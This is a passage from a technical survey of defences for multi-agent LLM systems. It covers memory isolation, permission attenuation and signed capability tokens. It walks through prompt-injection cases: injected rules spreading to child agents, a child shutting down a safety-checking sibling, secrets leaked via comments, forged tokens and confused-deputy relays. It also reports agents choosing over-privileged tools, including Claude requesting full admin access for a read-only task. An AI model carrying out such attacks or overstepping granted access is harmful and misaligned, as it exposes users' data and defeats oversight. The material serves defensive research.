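2. Memory isolation: m(b) ⊆ m(a) under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) under partial inheritance, and m(b) = ∅ under none, where σ(a, b) is the part that the parent selected. A child has no memory beyond what its mode allows.

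3. Resource access: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)). A child can use only the resources that belong to its role.

These rules are weaker than premise 2 because they only check a system against its own settings. A ticket child set to full inheritance would receive the passport number without breaking any of the rules. The rules are useful for finding software that ignores its settings or has none.

### Where existing frameworks break the rules

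Cai and colleagues examined three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw (a very widely used personal agent), Hermes and Agent Zero. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent, asked whether the damage could spread, and found four faults. Their main tests used OpenClaw version 3.13, probably the release of 13 March 2026, with mostly default settings plus command-line access.

OpenClaw broke memory isolation at creation by copying the parent's whole operational state into the child. The child's memory therefore equaled the parent's, m(b) = m(a), whatever the intended mode. In the test, the researchers gave the main agent a rule about reading a certain file, then created a child to tell jokes about history. The child also followed the rule, although nobody had given it that instruction. If every agent copies its memory into its children, a single injection in the main agent reaches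 all its descendants.

OpenClaw also broke memory isolation over time. A child gets a snapshot of its parent's memory when it is created, and later changes to the parent's memory don't reach it. If the traveller moves the trip to June, the child keeps searching in May. If someone finds hostile text in the parent's memory and deletes it, the child still has its copy and may act on it. The researchers demonstrated only a narrower problem, in which the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, and a child then changed the file without the main agent finding out. Missing notifications cause both problems, but the demonstration involved an outdated check on a file rather than an outdated copy of the parent's memory.

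The resource rule failed because OpenClaw gave every child, whatever its role, all tools except four for managing sessions. A child whose instructions had nothing to do with running programs could install a program that started again after a reboot. The researchers had enabled the command line themselves, so this test shows what OpenClaw passes to a child but not what a default installation exposes.

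Termination scope failed when a session-based child that reported Bitcoin prices shut down a sibling that was tracking them, only because it received a message with instructions to do so. An attacker could use this fault to shut down an agent that performs safety checks.

All four faults also appeared with models from five other vendors, which supports Cai and colleagues' view that the framework causes the faults. The researchers give no success rates, so the tests show that the faults exist but not how reliably an attacker could use them.

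Hermes and Agent Zero create only task-oriented children, so they avoid the termination fault, which needs a session-based child. Children start from a prompt written for their role, so hostile text in the parent's memory reaches them only if the parent includes it. Snapshots still go out of date, and neither framework ties a child's tools to its role. Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands, which makes the resource fault harder to exploit. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results to missing features rather than deliberate security design. If either framework added session-based children, the other faults could come with them.

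### A registry, labelled memory and a revocation log

Cai and colleagues propose a remedy for each fault. They reason through how each remedy would have stopped their own tests, but they do not measure a working version.

One proposal uses a registry to control tool access and termination. When a parent creates a child, the registry records the child's capabilities and the resources its role allows, and a separate component checks every later call against that record. A parent cannot grant anything it lacks, and only an agent's parent can receive the power to terminate it. Nobody can change the record after creation, so a hijacked child cannot persuade anyone to expand its access. But the mediator cannot narrow the record either. If the traveller decides partway through that one fare site is untrustworthy, the mediator has to end the child handling tickets and create a new one.

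For inherited memory, they propose dividing the parent's memory into segments and giving each a label, for example public, task-local or privileged in rising order of sensitivity. The child's role has a clearance on the same scale, and the child receives

m(b) = {seg ∈ m(a) : ℓ(seg) ⊑ ρ(b)},

which means every segment whose label ℓ(seg) is no higher than the role's clearance. A ticket child with the lowest clearance would receive public segments only.

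To deal with outdated copies, Cai and colleagues propose a log that the parent controls and every child can read, where entries can be added but not removed. Before using an inherited item, the child checks whether the parent has revoked that item's segment since t₀. This helps an honest child notice that the dates have changed, but it does little against a hijacked child, which can skip the check. They also suggest a stronger version in which the framework does the check itself and rejects or delays any action based on outdated information.

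Even the stronger version cannot undo the effect of text that a model has already read. If hostile text has influenced the child's plan, the framework may not be able to identify which of the child's actions depend on it. Revocation also cannot restore the secrecy of information the child has already sent out, such as a passport number. If the parent discovers hostile text that a child may have inherited, it is safer to terminate the child and start another from a clean state.

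### Whether the labels can be right

Passing memory to a child agent by label works only if the memory is labelled correctly when it is written. Cai and colleagues leave correct labelling to future work, even though the remedy depends on it.

The traveller might write, "We leave on the 3rd, and my passport number is on the attached scan, ending 417." If this is stored as one segment, labelling it public gives part of the passport number to every child, while labelling it privileged withholds the departure date from the child that needs it. Splitting the sentence solves the problem only if the splitter recognises each sensitive part, which in ordinary conversation takes a person's or a model's judgement. In OpenClaw, the model already decides whether to keep information in the chat history or save it to a file. If it also chose the labels, a prompt injection could make it choose the wrong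 ones.

A more basic problem is that the proposed labels record how sensitive a segment is, not whether its source is trustworthy. In Cai and colleagues' example, the filter withholds the main agent's rule from the joke-telling child because the rule is in a task-local segment. Text from a fare site is public, so it would naturally receive the lowest sensitivity label, and the filter would pass it to every child, including any hostile instructions it contained. Protecting integrity requires a second label that records how trustworthy the source is.

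The code that writes memory is also likely to contain ordinary software errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, derived a classification of weaknesses in local agents and tested it on 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw. One category covers flaws that let untrusted text enter a prompt or stored memory and reach the model, perhaps much later, as though it were a trusted instruction. They also point out that every component of a local agent, including the one that writes memory, runs with the full privileges of the user who started it. If that component made a labelling error, no other safeguard would contain the damage.

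*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which the surrounding program, rather than the model, labels data for sensitivity and trust according to where it came from. When the agent combines several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. A source's labels count even when the model seems to have ignored that source, since nobody can be sure that it did. The labels also stay on data that passes from parent to child, so an agent cannot remove a secret's label by giving the secret to a child.

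This caution can also block harmless messages. Once the parent has read the passport scan, the system would treat even "Lisbon to Oslo, 3 May" as if it were as sensitive as the scan. A child cleared only for ordinary data could not receive that message unless someone with special authority lowered its sensitivity label. A trip agent could avoid this by creating the ticket child before opening the scan. If the work can't be done in that order, the system must either refuse harmless messages or let something judge which messages are harmless.

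### Making every permission explicit

Agent libOS also treats permissions differently from the frameworks that Cai and colleagues tested. An agent needs an explicit capability for each kind of resource, and seeing a tool in its list does not give it permission to use that tool. A child's capabilities can match its parent's or be narrower, but never wider. When the system creates a new agent from a saved copy of an agent's state, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have since been revoked. The mediator can therefore take a permission away, which the fixed registry does not allow.

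In Zhang's main tests, the system completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119 for each). Zhang designed the tests to check the system's own rules, so they don't measure how often it would fail against a determined attacker. The system doesn't prevent hostile text from changing an agent's plans, and Zhang doesn't claim that it provides the isolation of an operating system kernel. Its trusted computing base is large and includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system and the person who approves requests.

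Quine relies on the operating system to keep agents' memories separate, but it passes files and environment variables to a child by default. Agent libOS tracks each permission but depends on a large amount of ordinary software to enforce them. A mediator could combine the two approaches by running the child in a separate process with an empty environment and giving it only explicitly listed capabilities.

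### What current agents pass on

Popular agents have mostly not adopted either design. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw in May 2026, choosing the most popular GitHub project in each of four categories, and found no deliberate isolation of context in any of them. This finding concerns tools that run one after another within a single agent, not the creation of child agents. All the tools' results go into the same context, where one tool's output can influence how the agent uses the next. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which protects the computer but does not separate one tool's results from another's. The paper suggests running each skill in a fresh context with narrowly defined capabilities, which would amount to creating a restricted child for each skill.

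According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary child agent now starts with a clean transcript unless its parent asks for a copy. OpenClaw had already documented this default in its May 2026 release. A child attached to its own chat thread still gets a copy of the parent's conversation by default. This probably explains what happened with the joke-telling child, which was session-based and ran on the chat service Discord. A mediator for OpenClaw should therefore explicitly request a clean context every time.

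In Hermes, a child agent always starts with a new conversation. *Subagent Delegation*, a guide from Hermes's developer, Nous Research, warns that a parent that writes only "Fix the error" will fail, because the child can't tell which error the parent means. The parent has to put everything the child needs into the task message, and may include more than the child needs.

A child that starts with a fresh conversation can still look up stored information. According to Agent Zero's *Multi-Agent Cooperation*, a child has its own context but can use the same stored memory, knowledge and skills as its parent. It could find a passport number saved in that memory with one search. Hermes blocks children from writing to shared memory, but they work in the parent's folder by default and automatically receive the project's instruction files. OpenClaw's children also load startup files from the agent's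 workspace.

Two OpenClaw settings together appear to let a child retrieve its parent's conversation, in shortened and redacted form, even if the child started without that conversation. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* gives most children a tool for reading the history of other sessions, so that they can manage children of their own. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can reach sessions across the whole installation. The ticket child doesn't need this tool, so the mediator should remove it.

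Credentials are harder to separate. According to an older edition of its documentation, OpenClaw always makes the main agent's login details available to children as a fallback, and fully separate credentials for each agent are "not supported yet". In Hermes, children inherit the parent's keys to the company that runs the model. These keys don't open the traveller's accounts, but a hijacked child could run up charges with them. The mediator can avoid giving children these keys by calling the model on their behalf.

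Child agents still inherit most tools by default. OpenClaw gives a child the tools of its parent, or of another agent the parent names, except for a fixed list that includes sending messages and scheduling later work. Narrowing the set further is optional. Hermes also removes a fixed list, but doesn't let the parent model choose a child's tools. Nous Research designed it this way so that the model couldn't give a child tools the parent lacks, but the model also can't restrict the child further. Developers can set tighter limits in code, since Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* accepts lists of allowed and blocked tools.

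The documentation suggests that both projects have dealt with termination. An OpenClaw child with no children of its own cannot cancel another session's work, and a Hermes agent can stop only agents that it or its descendants created. Hermes has also partly addressed outdated memory. A parent can send a correction to a working child, and if the child finishes before reading it, the result includes a note that the correction did not arrive. If the traveller moves the trip to June too late for the ticket child to change its search, the parent at least learns that the fares might be for May.

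## Keeping the child's permissions within the parent's

A child that starts with no permissions gets all of them from the mediator, usually because the parent has asked for them. Premise 3 lets the parent ask only for permissions it has. Passing on a grant no wider than one's own is called attenuation. Without this limit, an attacker who can steer the parent can escape the parent's restrictions by having it create a less restricted child.

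*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of them narrows permissions by default when one agent hands work to another, so developers have to do it themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack scenario in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. They work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents.

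### An exact rule for narrowing a grant

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a mediator built around attenuation. They write a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the set of labels on the data it may handle, O is the set of operations, S is the set of destinations, d is the number of further levels of delegation allowed, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. The prototype has no expiry time, though a deployment could add one.

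Let G_p be the parent's grant and G_c the grant it proposes for a child. DelegateGuard creates the child only if

purpose(G_c) ⪯ purpose(G_p), L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p, S_c ⊆ S_p and d_c < d_p.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. Purposes are paths, and ⪯ means that the child's path is the same as the parent's or continues it after a slash. For example, "trip/tickets" lies within "trip". DelegateGuard also refuses if someone has revoked the parent's grant or the parent's remaining depth is zero.

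For the trip, a parent might hold the grant below and propose either of two children.

| Field | Parent | Child accepted | Child refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | trip | trip/tickets | trip/tickets |
| Data | route, dates, number of travellers, passport, card | route, dates, number of travellers | route, dates, number of travellers |
| Operations | search, reserve, pay, delegate | search | search |
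| Destinations | fare sites A, B and C; the airline | fare sites A, B and C | fare sites A, B, C and D |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The refused child differs only in that its requested permissions include fare site D. Perhaps the parent read in an earlier result that D had cheaper tickets. The mediator doesn't have to judge whether that is true or whether D is trustworthy. It refuses to create the child because D is not among the parent's permitted destinations. If the traveller wants D searched, they have to add it to the parent's grant first.

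DelegateGuard checks an action's data, operation and destination separately, so the parent's grant in this table would permit submitting the passport number to fare site A as part of a reservation, although the traveller meant the number only for the airline. The mediator can prevent this by giving the parent two grants, one for searching the fare sites with the route and dates, and one for booking with the airline using the passport and card. The child's grant then comes from the search grant.

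Attenuation also conflicts with part of the reason for the split. The parent is supposed to stay away from the fare sites, but it can give the child access to them only if its own grant includes them. A misled parent could then open the sites itself. The mediator needs a way to mark a permission that the parent may pass on but not use, which DelegateGuard's grants lack.

### Why permissions cannot grow along a chain

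Suppose the traveller gives the parent grant G₀, the parent gives a child G₁, that child gives its own child G₂, and so on. The mediator creates Gₙ₊₁ only if it lies within Gₙ. Since a subset of a subset is a subset, it follows by induction that every grant lies within G₀. The mediator checks every action against one of these grants, so no agent in the chain can do anything that G₀ doesn't allow. The depth falls by at least one at every step, so the chain also has to end.

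Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove the same result for a wider definition of a grant, in which a child can't have any permitted effects that its parent lacks, and it keeps all of the parent's obligations and may gain more. If the parent needs the traveller's approval before paying, any child that it allows to pay needs that approval too. The paper presents a theoretical model, without measurements of a working system, and lists the conditions that must hold in practice for the proof to apply.

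The credential that an agent presents must carry the actual limits. Wei and Xiong give the example of a policy to send one summary to Alice. The policy becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the restriction to Alice. Similarly, permission to pay one airline up to 400 euros can become a key that gives access to the traveller's whole payment account.

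Every enforcement point must also be able to evaluate the limits it receives. A 400-euro limit written into a credential has no effect if the payment service can only check whether the key is valid. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends against putting card details in the context of an agent that books a holiday. Instead, the booking service would store the card, recognise the agent's credential and enforce an explicit spending limit. This places the limit with the organisation that takes the payment and requires that organisation to cooperate.

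Finally, the mediator must reserve shared budgets atomically, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, two children that may each spend up to the parent's limit of 400 euros could spend 800 between them. The mediator sets the money aside before a payment goes out and never lets reserved and spent money together exceed the budget. Agent libOS, Zhang's system of explicit permissions, likewise reserves limited resources before an action takes effect outside the system.

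### Comparing what permissions mean

The rule S_c ⊆ S_p is easy to check when both sets are lists of web addresses. Other permissions are harder to compare. A child that may "read case 123" has less access than a parent that may "read all records", but comparing the words doesn't show this. The mediator needs data showing that case 123 is one of the records. It must also check whether opening the case gives access to files the parent isn't allowed to read, because then the child's permission is not narrower.

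Many existing permissions are too vague for a useful comparison. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical permission such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the agent may read, for what task, how many times or until when. A child that receives the same "files.read" as its parent satisfies premise 3, but it can still read the passport scan if the parent can.

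Wei and Xiong propose comparing the effects of actions instead of the names of permissions. Each service would publish a signed list of the effects a call can have, given its arguments. Sending a summary to Alice and sending it to Bob would be different effects even though both use the same mail tool. The mediator would permit a call only if the grant included all its possible effects. This requires the lists to be complete. If a fare site listed "search" as only reading prices when it also placed a temporary hold on seats, the guarantee would fail without anyone noticing. Wei and Xiong consider completeness the hardest assumption to meet for services whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect.

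A system that records who gave permissions to whom still needs to compare the child's permissions with the parent's. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska simulated a medical reimbursement system in which a request passes from a patient's agent to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's agent. They tried fifteen attacks, and the system refused fourteen. In the remaining one, they added permission to approve the reimbursement to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The check on the delegation path accepted the change because it verified only the order of the participants and the final recipient. This tested only that check, and an outsider would also have needed the secret key that protected the record.

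*HDP* (2026), a protocol that traces an agent's actions back to a person, has a similar gap. Each handover has a signature covering the whole history before it, so nobody can alter an earlier step without detection. The seven verification steps check the version, expiry, signatures, order, chain length and session, but none compares one agent's permissions with the next agent's.

### Keeping grants in a registry or in signed tokens

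A mediator can keep all grants in a central registry, like the one Cai and colleagues proposed. In DelegateGuard's version, each entry records its parent entry, and an agent holds only an identifier that it cannot forge. A revocation takes effect immediately, but every enforcement point must be able to reach the registry. This is easy on the traveller's own computer and harder when an airline runs one of the agents.

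Alternatively, the agent can carry its grant in a cryptographically signed token. A service with the right key can check the token's contents without contacting whoever issued it. However, anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so careful designers tie each token to a particular agent. Dantuluri and Sundi built a token system with this protection and found that a stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity.

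A valid signature shows only that someone with the key produced the token. Donno and colleagues showed this by giving the hospital's agent the participants' shared secret key. The agent raised the maximum reimbursement from 120 to 9,000 euros and computed a new authentication code, and the altered request passed every check, including the insurer's. An agent that passes on a grant should therefore never hold a key that lets it rewrite the original.

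Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a token without such a key. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. The issuer, which knows a secret key K, gives the parent a token with identifier id and the code

t₀ = HMAC(K, id).

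To restrict the token to fare sites A, B and C, the parent writes that condition as c₁, computes

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁),

and gives the child id, c₁ and t₁, but not t₀. The child can add further conditions in the same way. It cannot remove c₁, because it would need t₀ and cannot derive it from t₁. The service that receives the token knows K, so it recomputes the codes and then checks that every condition holds.

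Macaroons also avoid part of the problem of comparing meanings, because nobody has to work out beforehand whether one permission is narrower than another. If a parent may read all records and adds the condition "only case 123", the child has to satisfy both conditions, so its access cannot exceed the parent's. But as Surapani and colleagues note, the service has to understand each condition. A service that didn't recognise "only case 123" would have to refuse the request, since ignoring the condition would let the child read all records.

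### Checking a chain from leaf to root

AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, uses signed tokens with a stricter rule. A token names the agent, an action a, a resource r, a limit b on the number of calls, and an expiry time e. A token for passing on permissions also records the remaining delegation depth d. If an agent passes on part of its permission, the new token must satisfy

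a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The action and resource must stay exactly the same, so the program never has to check whether one is narrower than another. But this means the parent can't narrow a token for "all fare sites" to three of them, and has to obtain a token that names those three from the start.

Suppose the parent has a token for 50 searches. It gives the ticket child a token for 20, and the ticket child gives a helper a token for 5 to check alternative dates. When the helper requests a search, AgentCap's gateway works back from the last token, the leaf, to the original one, the root:

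1. It checks that the ticket child signed the helper's token, that the token is no wider than the ticket child's limits were at the handover, and that nobody has revoked it.
2. It checks the ticket child's token against the parent's in the same way.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the parent's token and that AgentCap's policy engine, which issues the original tokens, signed it.

The gateway also confirms that the helper is the agent named in the token, that the request matches the permitted action and resource, and that the token has time and calls left. It checks the token again for every request and refuses the request if any check fails.

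Checking only the last token would not be enough. A hijacked ticket child could change the limit in its own token from 20 searches to 500, then give the helper a limit of 100. The helper's token would look properly narrowed, since 100 is less than 500. The gateway can detect the change only by checking the ticket child's own token, because the parent's signature doesn't match the altered version. Comparing each token's limit with the one before it catches a hijacked parent that signs a token for 500 searches although its own allows only 50. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a draft for a possible internet standard, therefore requires the service to check every link and reject the whole chain if one of them widens anything.

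Revocation also requires checking every link in the chain. If the traveller cancels the trip and the mediator revokes the parent's token, the signature on the helper's token is still valid. The helper might have a search queued, and its token might not expire for several minutes. AgentCap refuses the search because it finds the revoked token further up the chain. The gateway needs an up-to-date record of revocations for this check, so a service that checks tokens entirely offline would miss the cancellation. DelegateGuard provides the same protection by marking every grant below a revoked one as revoked in its registry.

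### What existing standards leave out

Many online services already use OAuth, the standard that lets users give an app access to data such as their calendar. An extension called token exchange lets a service trade the token it received for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can record who is acting now and, nested inside that record, who acted before.

That history is for information only, and services are not supposed to base access decisions on the earlier actors. Token exchange also doesn't define how services should preserve and check the history over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap, and the draft would add the missing rules. The standard allows the server that issues the new token to make it narrower than the old one but doesn't require it, so a mediator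 that uses token exchange for the trip has to apply the attenuation rule itself.

Agents from different organisations often communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for their messages and tasks. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that it doesn't show which person or system started a task, or the chain of agents that handled it. If a hotel's agent received a request through several other agents, it couldn't tell from the protocol alone whether the traveller had authorised the request.

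A proposed addition to A2A, called cA2A, would attach narrowing credentials to messages and keep a linked record of every handover. Wei and Xiong say its technical report describes checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system also rejected attempts to reuse part of a chain or join pieces of different chains, which an attacker might do to combine one traveller's approval with another's payment.

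### What the checks cost and what they prevent

The researchers measured the following times for their checks.

| System | What the researchers timed | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | One decision using the registry | 0.001–0.002 |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's token system | One decision | 0.0026 |
| AgentCap | A three-level chain of signed tokens | 0.151 |
| cA2A | Each handover in a chain | about 0.22 |
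| Donno and colleagues' reimbursement system | All security processing for a request | 5.11 |

The figures come from different computers and cover different amounts of work, so they don't show which design is fastest. They also mostly leave out network time. But a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds to respond, so none of these checks would noticeably slow the ticket search.

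Lost usefulness can be a bigger problem. AgentCap lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a system that narrows permissions and budgets along a chain and also looks for harmful combinations of permitted actions. On 949 AgentDojo cases that included attacks, usefulness fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the system's two settings. Both systems apply many other checks, so these figures don't measure the loss from attenuation alone.

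Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, such as sorting email and summarising contracts. It blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This mainly confirms that the program enforces its own rules, because every attack was an attempt to do something outside the grant or to use a revoked grant. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, offered little protection of their own, proposing what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases respectively.

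In longer conversations between agents, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacks without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it, and the agents still completed every task. All nine leaks occurred in a code review, where the hijacked agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read and put the secret in one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. A monitor that ignores a message's content and length can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret when the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same, so by permitting the first it also permits the second. An attacker who runs fare site A can likewise read whatever the ticket child includes in a search, so the passport number is safe only if the child never had it.

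Attenuation blocks some actions that a plain list of permitted destinations allows. Against 26 attacks, some of which stayed within the agents' permissions, DelegateGuard and such a list each let the same three leaks through, but DelegateGuard blocked ten other cases that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to continue after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send data it had no permission to handle to a permitted destination.

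Even that advantage depends on correct labels. In the attack tests, the agent declared which labels its data carried, so a hijacked agent could leave out the label for a secret. The program around the agents has to attach the labels instead, as it does in Agent libOS.

Attenuation also preserves any mistake in the original grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard was enforcing its rules correctly.

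### Permission and authority

Attenuation limits what the child may do itself. Researchers who study capability systems call this the child's permission and distinguish it from its authority, which also includes what the child can bring about through others. The ticket child isn't allowed to send email, but it could return a message saying that the fare is available only if the traveller's passport number reaches a certain email address within ten minutes. The parent, which is allowed to send email, might then send the number. Each agent would have stayed within its own permissions, but the parent would have become a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

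Let P(a) be the set of actions that agent a may perform, and let R(c) be the set of agents that child c can influence, directly or through others. The child's authority A(c) then satisfies

A(c) ⊆ P(c) ∪ ⋃ P(a), for all a in R(c).

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a related limit for skills, which are extensions that users install in an agent. If a skill can act only through capabilities it holds, its authority cannot exceed what its declared capabilities lead to, directly or indirectly. This limit can still be very wide. The ticket child reports to the parent, so if the parent follows what the child returns, the child's authority could include everything the parent may do. Removing permissions from the child would not change this.

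However, permissions provably cannot grow along a chain, so the parent and child together cannot exceed the grant that the traveller gave the parent. If that grant allows email only to the hotel and the other traveller, the child cannot get the parent to write to an attacker's address. The mediator therefore has to restrict the parent as carefully as the child, even though the parent works directly for the traveller.

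AgentCap can restrict the parent further by checking, as Kairos does, where the details of an action came from. A policy can mark some details as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap rejects any value for them that appears only in untrusted content. The parent couldn't pay an account it had learned of only from the child, but it could pay an airline the traveller had named. The check can't cover every detail, because the flight number and price have to come from the child's search.

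## Deciding which permissions a sub-task needs

A child's grant can stay within its parent's and still be far too wide, for example if it copies the parent's grant in full. In DelegateGuard's tests, even one unnecessary destination let most of the attacks through. Premise 4 therefore limits the grant to what the sub-task needs.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. If a programmer connects an agent using an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the programmer can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. In a reported attack, hostile text in a public repository led an agent with this much access to read its user's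 private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, and that token would not let the agent write the code.

Models don't reliably choose the weaker option themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough. Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked it.

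### Why nobody can read the needs off a program

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program, only a request in plain language that can change at any time. In their example, a user of GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right permissions can't be written until the user makes this request. They let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but give it no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

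The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026) counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. During a ticket search, sending the travel dates to a fare site is authorised and necessary, but reading the calendar is unnecessary because the parent has already supplied the dates.

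A grant must also be narrow in several respects. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires a tool, the arguments the agent may give it, how much of the output returns to the model, and what a child receives. A ticket child with only a search tool could still run any search if its grant didn't restrict the tool's arguments.

### Who can write the grant

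A developer knows the tools but not the task, so their rules have to cover everything users might ask for. An administrator knows which data each department handles and can set a limit for each role, but that limit also has to cover every task in that role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving permissions for the current task instead of attaching them to a lasting agent identity.

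The user knows the task best but may not write good rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, for example, which is practically the same as allowing everything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested user-written permission rules with 113 people without a software background. Participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on a model's review. The rest wrote a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private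 information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions individually, and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. The experiment suggests that travellers asked to write their own grants would set few firm limits, though it doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules because the three designs differed in several ways.

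A model can write a grant for every task in seconds, but it makes mistakes that are easy to miss. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined policies that a model wrote in a single attempt. When a policy depended on who owned something, the model left out that condition 60 percent of the time. A typical error turned access for "the assigned nurse" into access for every nurse. The model also made mistakes in 62.5 percent of the policies that should deny something, often by leaving out the explicit prohibition. A missing prohibition matters less for a child that starts with no permissions, since the mediator refuses whatever the grant doesn't list. A missing condition is worse because it widens a permission that the grant does list.

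These weaknesses suggest dividing the work. Developers and administrators can set outer limits for all tasks, and a model can propose narrower permissions for each task based on the user's request. Fixed code then checks that the proposal stays within the limits.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the run

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system along these lines. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. For the ticket child, one rule could allow the flight search only from Lisbon to Oslo on the two travel dates. Progent applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and refuses any call that no rule covers.

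The policy can change as the agent learns more:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of available tools and writes the initial policy.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether that call could make a change necessary. It doesn't see the call's result yet, so hostile text in the result can't affect this decision.
3. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
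4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, compares the two policies. Progent applies the new one immediately if it is narrower or equally wide. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ counts as a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and as an expansion if it allows even one call that P does not. This is the attenuation rule applied over time instead of from parent to child. Hostile text may fool the model that proposes the new policy, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval. It could still lead the model to narrow the policy until the task fails.

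On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. Policy updates reduced it further to 1.0 percent, even though the researchers had Progent accept every expansion to imitate a careless user. Task completion stayed about the same. On the ASB benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

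Refusing every expansion of permissions stopped slightly more attacks than accepting them all, and human review stopped every attack. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients and would recognise a malicious address, so the human-review result shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions.

Most defences look weaker when attackers can revise injections that fail. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested this with a program that rewrites injections depending on whether earlier versions worked. They highlight five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The rewritten attacks again succeeded against four of them, but not against Progent.

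These experiments provide little evidence about whether the grants were as narrow as possible, because an unnecessary permission affects the attack success rate only if some attack in the benchmark uses it. The researchers also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every AgentDojo task. In Progent, a general rule that allows a call takes priority over the task-specific policy, so the model could not have withdrawn those tools. If a mediator uses this design for child agents, its general rules should only forbid calls.

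Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because no limit on tool calls can stop them. Similarly, a hijacked child agent handling tickets could recommend an overpriced airline using only the permissions its task needs.

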